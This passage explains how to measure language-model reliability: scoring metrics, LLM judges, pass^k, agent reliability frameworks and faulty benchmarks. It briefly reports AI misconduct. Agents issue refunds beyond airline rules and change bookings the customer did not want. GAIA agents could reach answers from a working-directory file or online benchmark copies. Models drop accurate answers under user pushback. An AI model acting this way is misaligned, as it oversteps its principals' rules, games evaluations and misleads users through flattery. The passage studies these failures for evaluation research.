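Strict and graded scores can rank models differently. Li and colleagues measured both exact match and edit similarity in CipherBank, the test in which models worked out a cipher from three examples. The table shows results on a shift-of-13 cipher for models released by early 2025. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average similarity of the answers that were not exact matches.

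| Model | Exact match | Average similarity | Similarity of inexact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 0.992 | 0.97 |
| o1 | 60% | 0.832 | 0.58 |
| o1-mini | 46% | 0.976 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% | 0.960 | 0.94 |

o1 decoded more texts perfectly than o1-mini, but its failures were much worse. Someone who needs finished texts should prefer o1. Someone who can pay a person to correct them might prefer o1-mini, whose inexact answers had roughly six wrong characters in a text of average length. Those characters may be hard to correct, however. Li and colleagues found that models often made mistakes in names, which a reader can't easily repair from context.

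Low similarity scores can also overstate how much of a text a model decoded. Across all nine ciphers, Llama 3.1 70B decoded only 0.4% of texts exactly, yet its average similarity was 0.48. Several of the ciphers left digits, spaces and punctuation in place, so part of the text was correct before the model began.

### How a metric shapes apparent progress

Exact-match scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. It requires every token to be right, so per-token accuracies multiply, as step accuracies do in a long task that must be flawless. At 99% accuracy per token, a 50-token answer is exactly right 61% of the time.

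| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all 50 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong tokens, but the model still fails almost every time when judged only by exact match, at 8%. Raising per-token accuracy from 95% to 99% increases exact match to 61%.

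The choice of score matters in a long dispute about whether models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps came mainly from how researchers chose to score the answers. They gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of different sizes. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size, but the edit distance between the models' answers and the correct ones fell smoothly. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models were occasionally right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under exact match or an all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions.

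An example in a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, fits this argument. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, single-digit accuracy is the cube root of these figures, or 22%, 43% and 93%. It rose by 64 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by 44 between the last two. The apparent acceleration in whole-answer accuracy therefore disappears when digits are scored separately, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

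Later work has challenged both the smooth scores and the conclusion. Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one token is wrong, but the sum is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and predicted exact match poorly.

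A smooth score can also improve when a model has learned nothing about the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues used several scores, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each is right equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it is no better at picking the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raised this objection, and found that jumps on two sets of exam questions remained under continuous scores.

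Berti and colleagues also describe a newer explanation from a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, who trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appeared, some training runs learned the task and others failed. The share that learned it grew smoothly with size, so a single series of models could show either a jump or a gradual rise by chance. Runs still split into successes and failures when the study used a continuous score.

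*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes whether these abilities appear suddenly as contested. The choice of score probably explains many of the jumps but not all. A jump in exact match is also real for anyone who needs the whole answer, since the largest model in the addition example got ten times as many sums right as the one before it.

### When to be strict

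Graded scores are more useful to people building a model. If no answer is ever completely right, exact match can't distinguish a model that is improving from one that isn't. Graded scores also help developers work out what to fix. A developer who saw o1's results on the cipher would look for whole texts that had gone wrong, while one who saw o1-mini's results would look for errors in single letters.

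Strict scoring suits tasks where any error spoils the result. A 40-character login key with one wrong character doesn't work, and a payment to an account number with one wrong digit fails or goes to the wrong person.

For most other work, an answer that is 98% right is nearly a success if someone can find and fix the remaining 2% with much less effort than redoing the whole job. Correcting one wrong word in a 50-word decoded message takes a second, but finding it may mean decoding all 50 words again.

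### Judges that accept broken code

Writing tests and marking answers by hand take time, so many developers use a second language model as the judge. Fetanat's study shows that a judge's score can change very little even when the answers get much worse.

Fetanat repeated an evaluation of small models on 421 programming problems. In the repeat, for unknown reasons, Python could not parse 67% of one model's programs, compared with 0.4% the first time. Nearly all of these had an extra or mismatched closing bracket. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each program right or wrong without running it, using a correct solution for reference. The score it gave the model fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

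This is partly because Fetanat counted a problem as solved if the judge accepted any of 32 attempts, and Python could still read a third of the programs. On single attempts, the judge gave the damaged model 68% and the original 84%, so it did detect a difference. But it accepted 61% of the programs that Python couldn't read. Fetanat also added an extra bracket to every readable program from the original model. None of these programs could run, but the judge still gave them 92% over 32 attempts.

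This was a single incident, and the judge was a 2024 model that had to answer with one character and no reasoning, so newer judges may do much better. A syntax check, which takes almost no time, would have revealed the damage. It would not have shown which programs worked, however. With 128 attempts, the damaged model solved 67% of the problems if Fetanat counted programs that the judge accepted and Python could read, but only 28% if they had to pass the tests. (The missing function names make the second figure too low.)

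Other studies from 2026 also found judges too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which a judge named a student's main mistake and still gave the solution too many marks.

Adding more judges may not help much, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that one automatic judge had made with high confidence. Three language models marked the same items and repeated the errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Some of these apparent errors may be odd human labels, since a clear reading of the marking criteria could lead every judge to the same answer.

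The program that reads a judge's verdicts can also make near-miss errors. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a very small model at first seemed to answer every trivia question correctly because the program searched the verdicts for "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT".

These failures don't rule out using a model as a judge. Ellis and colleagues tuned their judge on experts' labels and tested it on cases it had not seen, which gives a reason to trust it on similar transcripts. Fetanat's judge was not tuned on experts' labels for the programs it marked.

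### Failures that matter to a particular user

The same error can matter to one user and not to another. "Start" for "begin" is harmless to the drivers but not to a lawyer who has to quote the message. In November 2026, Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argued that a reliability figure means little until someone specifies the users, what they ask for and which failures count. For a conventional program,

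probability of failure = the sum, over all possible requests, of P(request) × F(request)

where P is how often the user makes a request and F is 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. For a language model, F would be the share of runs that fail.

GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would be right 87% of the time, compared with 59% if those proportions were reversed.

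Counting a system's faults can mislead for the same reason. Zhao cites a classic study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a better claim. A company will accept an assistant for billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a failure of severity 3 or higher, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private account details. Its tests put the failure rate at 1.8%, with an upper confidence limit of 2.9%, so it should not accept the assistant yet. Twelve such failures in 667 independent conversations would produce those figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need to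 test about 1,400 conversations to bring the upper limit down to 2.5%, and more if the judge sometimes mislabels failures. Zhao presents the approach as a research programme, and nobody has yet tested the whole of it.

### Distance, severity and noticeability

No single score captures all of this, so evaluators should record how far each failed answer is from the right one, how much harm it could do, and how easily someone would notice the error. The table lists these for the three errors from the start of the section and for Fetanat's surplus bracket.

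| Error | Distance | Severity | How someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "now" for "not" | 1 character | Danger to life | By decoding the message again |
| "start" for "begin" | 5 characters | None for the drivers | By decoding the message again |
| 7,480 for 1,480 | 1 character | 6,000 euros overpaid | By checking the invoice |
| Surplus bracket | 1 character | The program won't run | By trying to run it |

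Measuring how far an answer is from the correct one helps developers find the cause of an error, provided they state the unit. People who know how others will use the answer have to judge how severe an error is. Severity also needs its own score, as in Rabanser and colleagues' framework, so that high accuracy doesn't hide severe errors. To measure how noticeable errors are, evaluators can mix faulty answers with good ones, give reviewers their usual amount of time, and count how many faults they catch.

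Scorers need to consider an error's severity together with how noticeable it is, because most errors do harm only if nobody catches them. If checks catch 90% of the errors that would cost 6,000 euros when missed, those errors cost an average of 600 euros each, which is less than the 900-euro average for errors that would cost 1,000 euros when missed but are caught only 10% of the time.

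## Testing whether a model is right every time

Even a carefully scored answer doesn't show whether the model would get the same question right again. To find out, evaluators have to ask each question several times and decide whether the model must be right at least once or every time.

### Right once or right every time

A programmer who gets five versions of a program from a model, and can test them all, needs only one that works. The relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is right. An airline that uses a model to answer the same refund question from five customers needs all five answers to be right. The relevant measure is then pass^k, the chance that all k runs are right. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others,

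pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With a single run, both equal p, the model's chance of success on each run. With more runs, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. At p = 80%, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%, so the same model could look nearly perfect to a programmer who needs one working answer and quite poor to an airline that needs every answer to be right.

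The table shows these measures for two systems that are each right 90% of the time. It also shows their outcome consistency, which is Rabanser and colleagues' average of (2p − 1)².

| Measure | Always fails the same tenth | Fails any task one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Evaluators have to calculate pass^5 for each task and then average the results. If they started from the average accuracy, they would get 0.9⁵, or 59%, for both systems.

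The system with fixed failures is easier to use safely, but it loses much of this advantage if its users can't recognise the tasks it fails and send them to a person. The other system is easier to improve, because a majority vote would remove most of its errors.

In practice, evaluators don't know p and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a model gets c of n runs right, they can work out what share of all possible groups of k runs would have succeeded:

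pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose a model gets five of six runs right. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them leave out the wrong run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group of four contains a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

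### Sixteen right answers

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests whether models are right on variants of a question as well as on repeated runs. It has 136 families of four questions, each with an original (seed) question and three variants. A variant tests the same skill but might rename the objects or rearrange a picture, and its answer may differ. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models, without tools.

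Their strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

That drop is smaller than independent errors would produce. The table compares the measured results with two calculations. One treats all 16 answers as independent and raises single-try accuracy to the 16th power. The other treats only the four questions as independent and raises pass^4 to the fourth power.

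| Model | Right on one try | 16 right, if all answers were independent | 16 right, if only questions were independent | Measured family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |

The measured results are far above the first calculation because errors cluster on particular questions. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pass@4 of 97.9% was almost the same as its accuracy on one try, so extra tries hardly ever helped. Nearly all its errors must have come from about 11 of the 544 questions, which it almost never got right. Across all 18 models, only about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed on all six runs. The rest came from questions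 that it failed on only some runs.

The measured results are only slightly above the second calculation, so a model's failure on one question was a weak guide to its results on the variants. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question. But different models often failed the same question. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of its 108 runs failed. The other three questions had 11 failed runs in total, so testing the models only on those three would have given little reason to expect trouble with the fourth.

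Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability. Their evidence is that the top models got at least one right answer in almost every family. But one right answer in 16 is a very low standard, which a model could meet while failing three of the four questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures look more like a lack of ability, at least with those particular pictures and words, than inconsistent use of an ability it has.

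Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort the errors, and it attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. The most common problems were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). It classed the error as a near miss in 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, while a second model did so in 32%. In 42 failures on simple text procedures, the tested model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer, as in the STAZ example.

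More reasoning helped much less on tasks with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on families without images and between 64% and 89% on families with images, so people who use models only for text should expect fewer of these failures.

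Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions and variants that at least one earlier model had failed, so none of these figures is a failure rate for everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models they evaluated came out after they had collected the questions, so the selection did not target those models directly. But newer models may share the weaknesses of the earlier models used to select the questions.

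The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Human participants, working without calculators or other tools, got 90.8% of the final seed questions right, lower than the leading models' scores on a single try. Each person answered a seed question once and nobody tried the variants, so a human score for 16 answers would require a separate experiment.

### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

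Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, look beyond whether agents get the right result each time. Their framework has twelve metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measure them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, paraphrased instructions | Compare accuracy with and without each disturbance |
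| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Have the agent rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | Tasks without rule violations, severity of violations | Have a language model check the record of each task |

They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). The 165 GAIA questions they used may require browsing the web, reading files and running code. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples of failures on these airline tasks. One model refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100. Another moved all of a customer's flights to business class, though the customer wanted the return flights in economy.

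Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency did not. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but carry them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

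Two OpenAI models show the pattern on τ-bench. The figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |

Outcome consistency barely changed, yet GPT-5.5 was much more likely to succeed repeatedly. Since (2p − 1)² = 4p² − 4p + 1, the average of p² is

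(outcome consistency + 4 × accuracy − 1) / 4

If a model has probability p of succeeding at a task, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is p². Averaged across tasks, this chance rose from about 55% for GPT-5.2 to about 75% for GPT-5.5.

The two measures differ because outcome consistency is as high for an agent that always fails as for one that always succeeds. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 90%, its outcome consistency would be 0.64 both before and after, while its pass^5 would rise from almost 0% to 59%. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent (16.7%) scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, and the most accurate (80.0%) scores 0.85.

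Rabanser and colleagues' reliability score is designed to exclude most of the benefit of higher accuracy. It also had limited room to rise, because most models already handled tool faults and changed data formats well. Its slow rise therefore doesn't mean that users' chances of getting a right answer every time have barely improved over the past two years.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

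A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only in this case, and that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

The range of possible pass^5 values at a given accuracy shows how much the objection depends on the model's accuracy. Pass^5 is lowest when a model is equally likely to fail every task, and highest when it always fails the same tasks.

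| Accuracy | Lowest pass^5 | Highest pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

At 80%, accuracy alone leaves a great deal unknown. At 99.9%, it almost settles the matter for five runs, though not for a thousand. (Confirming a failure rate that low takes thousands of trials.)

The results on elementary questions partly support the objection. Kelly and colleagues ranked their 18 models by family pass^4, but ranking them by accuracy on one try would have swapped only two pairs of adjacent models. Family pass^4 therefore adds little for someone choosing between those models. It is more useful for showing how far even the best one is from being right every time.

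Measuring reliability separately from accuracy matters more for agents of middling accuracy. Two agents in Princeton's tracker had almost the same accuracy, 50.3% and 49.9%, but their outcome consistency was 0.55 and 0.67. Users of the second agent would have learned more easily which tasks to give it. Accuracy on the standard wording also doesn't measure how an agent will respond to a paraphrase or how much harm its failures do.

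Some of the improvement in calibration may reflect higher accuracy. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after every task. If it succeeds on 20% of tasks, its confidence is too high by 70 points, and its calibration score is 0.30. If a later version succeeds on 85% of tasks and still always reports 90%, the score rises to 0.95, even though the agent is no better at judging its own work. Its discrimination would not improve. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, so this effect could be large on that benchmark. It can't fully explain GPT-5.5's better calibration, because that model's discrimination also improved.

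### When variety is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone using a model to think of shop names wants different suggestions each time. An agent that can reach its goal in several ways may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out any metric that conflicts with their purpose.

The objection applies mainly to the metrics for actions and their order. Outcome consistency depends only on whether each run succeeds, so five different lists of good names would score 1. The five different wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave when it multiplied 19 by 264 would also score 1, although a user would hardly call them consistent.

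Variation in a model's steps is still a problem when people have to check how the work was done. A bank may want every refund to follow the same steps in the same order so that an auditor can review them. The order in which a research assistant reads its sources, however, may not matter.

### How the overall score depends on its parts

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The table shows this calculation for the agents with the highest and lowest overall scores in Princeton's tracker.

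| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Lowest score | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between their overall scores. Without it, the gap would shrink from 0.18 to 0.06. A company that never shows anyone the agent's confidence might reasonably leave predictability out.

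The scores also depend on choices made within each dimension. The predictability score uses only the Brier score, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. The consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally, so an agent that varied in resource use could lose as many points as one that varied in whether it succeeded.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare but severe harm. They calculate it as

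safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

An agent that caused the most severe kind of harm on 1% of tasks would score 0.99 on safety. Averaging that score with the other dimensions would raise the agent's overall score, even though one customer in a hundred would suffer serious harm. The paper therefore recommends treating safety as a requirement, whatever the agent's other scores.

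Even the formula for a single metric can change the results. An early version of outcome consistency used a variance estimate that was slightly too large for this purpose, so any task on which the runs disagreed scored zero. In the corrected version, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, and a task with three successes scores 0.04. Princeton changed the formula after four readers independently reported the mistake.

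### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a model that is always right will score 95%. Evaluators could easily conclude that it fails one time in twenty, and a model that repeated those mistakes would score higher.

Another group of researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including wrong target results and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, and compared these with results on the full set to measure the effect of the errors. Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 tasks, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

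Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give one model's results at the "xhigh" level of reasoning.

| Measure | Original 50 tasks | Cleaned 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.676 | 0.810 |
| Discrimination | 0.623 | 0.747 |
| Tasks with the same outcome on every run | 22 of 50 | 14 of 26 |

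(The last row comes from consistency scores of 0.440 and 0.538. They appear to use the old formula, which in effect counted the tasks on which all the runs agreed.)

Wrong answer keys affect these measures differently. If an agent solves a task correctly on all five runs but the key is wrong, all five are marked as failures. The agent's accuracy falls, and its well-founded confidence looks like overconfidence, but its outcome consistency stays at 1 because all five runs still have the same result. An ambiguous task can lower consistency, since the agent may interpret it differently on different runs. The tasks left after cleaning may be easier than the ones removed, so the errors may not explain the whole rise in accuracy.

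A fault that appears on only some runs lowers pass^k more than it lowers the single-run score. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. Suppose this simulated customer gives the agent wrong information in 5% of conversations, and this always makes the agent fail. A flawless agent would score 95% on single runs, but only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, on pass^5.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of agents' work on the airline tasks and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated pass^5 by nearly 50%. They also found failures that did not show in the scores and could be catastrophic in real use. Correcting the tasks can therefore raise an agent's score without making the agent safe to use.

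Faulty tests can also make agents look too reliable. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, where the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing would pass the automatic check on these tasks every time, giving it a perfect pass^k. On GAIA, Princeton found that agents could get the correct answers from a file in their working directory or from online copies of the benchmark. It blocked both routes before producing its final results.

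### Platinum benchmarks

When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, researchers often blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to something harder. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was justified. They proposed "platinum" benchmarks, which have so few errors and ambiguities that a perfect score is possible, and made them from parts of 15 existing test sets.

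To find bad questions, they gave every question to several leading models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One removed question begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.

| Test set | Questions checked | Removed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
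| GSM8K (school word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| HotpotQA (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |

On most of the test sets, bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But on most of the cleaned sets, no model got everything right. Several models had trouble saying which of two events came second, and in some cases named the first event more than 85% of the time. The faulty questions had made this repeatable near miss hard to see. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the results show what noisy benchmarks can hide rather than how often current models fail.

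The cleaning method misses a wrong answer in the key if every model agrees with it, because nobody then inspects the question. The shared mistake continues to count as correct. This is a real possibility, since different models often fail on the same question.

Newly written questions can be faulty too. Kelly and colleagues removed the families whose seed question people found too hard, which left 251. An audit then removed 115 of these because of ambiguities, wrong answers, unsuitable variants or problems with automatic grading. Such faults matter more when the measure is strict. If 1% of the questions in the final test still had a wrong answer in the key, and these were spread at random, a flawless model would fail about 4% of the families. That is more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's measured shortfall of 7.6%. However, when Kelly and colleagues checked the failures with another language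 model, it flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct.

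## Noticing errors before they do harm

Suppose the clinic's manager is about to publish the 70% recovery rate the model reported, when the true rate is 54%. The model's own uncertainty might prevent this, as might a second model, a program that recalculates the rate, or a person who reads the report. But as Zhao points out, any such check can miss real failures or reject acceptable work.

### The model's own confidence

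A model's stated confidence can help people decide which answers to check, but only if it is lower for the wrong answers. The table compares three hypothetical models that each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. A reviewer has time to check 200 answers from each model and starts with the answers given the lowest confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers that are right | Errors found in 200 checks |
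|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 1,000 | 900 | about 20 of 100 |
| B | 99% on 800, 54% on 200 | 792 of the 800, 108 of the 200 | 92 of 100 |
| C | 70% on 800, 60% on 200 | 792 of the 800, 108 of the 200 | 92 of 100 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer who used Model A's confidence to choose which answers to check would find only as many errors as by picking at random. Model C is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as Model B's does. Users could correct Model C's percentages from past results, but no correction would make Model A's confidence useful for finding errors.

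One measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while B and C score 0.90. In the Princeton tests, discrimination had improved less consistently than calibration.

A model's confidence is least likely to reveal an error that the model makes consistently. If the clinic's model averages the two percentages on every run, nothing in its working would lower its confidence. Comparing several runs would not reveal the error either, because they would all agree.

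Someone who asks a question only once can't see whether the answer would change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. In the subtitle, Full Fact blames a "confidence problem", and an outdated benefit rate does look the same as a current one unless the chatbot adds a warning.

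Asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute for such a warning. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which models abandoned accurate answers when users pushed back. A model that changes its answer under pressure may therefore have been right the first time.

A warning also has to change what happens next. For example, an agent that doubts its answer could look something up. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested whether expressions of doubt have this effect by adding one sentence to the end of a model's chain of thought, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool.

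In a test of nine open models on two sets of questions, every model called a tool more often after a sentence expressing doubt than after one expressing confidence, on both sets. The median difference across the 18 combinations of model and question set was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

Saxena and Upadhyay then checked whether the models had changed their decisions on the right problems. A model should ask for help with problems it fails alone and answer the ones it can solve. A median of 42% of the changed decisions met this standard, only about 2 points better than chance. Even when the prompt offered a free expert who was always right, the models answered 19% to 96% of problems by themselves.

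The added sentence was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so only the model's own estimate of its ability could have directed the changes in tool use to the right problems. The models did have some ability to make this estimate. Without the added sentence, they called the tool slightly more often on problems they would have failed, by a median of 5.6 points. The experiment didn't test accurate warnings, which might be useful given how strongly the models responded to an arbitrary sentence.

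### A second model

A second model can check the whole answer by redoing its reasoning. It may find that the clinic's rate should count patients, or it may average the percentages too and agree with the first model. Chatbots have also struggled with simple fact-checking. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions a trial earlier in 2026 in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims.

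*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on subtler errors. It used 888 proofs that models had written for university mathematics problems. Experts with doctoral-level training marked each proof, separating fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. *Hard2Verify*, a similar test from 2025, is stricter and counts every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong. The table shows some of the *AdvancedMathBench* results, in percent. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also matched the experts' analysis.

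| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Models that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting flawed ones, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better undergraduate proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and rejected only about half as many flawed ones. Kong and colleagues had favoured proofs that another model judged inconsistently when it checked them repeatedly, so these flaws were probably harder to spot than most. Newer models may also do better.

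The value of a checker's approval depends on how often the answers are right to begin with. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The next table applies this to two of the models, supposing that they would judge other proofs as they judged these.

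| Checker | Half the proofs are right | One in 10 is right | One in 100 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 15% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| One that never accepts a wrong proof | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that checks proofs fairly well is of little use when correct proofs are rare, because most of the proofs it accepts will still be wrong.

Checking more than once can help. Kong and colleagues also trained a checker on the experts' marks, and it accepts a proof only if all eight of its attempts judge the proof valid. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of catching a flaw, eight attempts would catch it 94% of the time. But if each attempt also had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a valid proof, the checker would accept only 66% of valid proofs. More attempts also won't catch a flaw that the model misses every time. *Do We Need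 Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models were up to about 10% less accurate than leading models and up to about 25% less consistent between attempts, and that better prompts could close the gap in accuracy.

### What a reviewing model leaves out

Something missing from an answer is harder to notice than something wrong in it, because a reviewer can question each item on a list but has to think of any missing item themselves.

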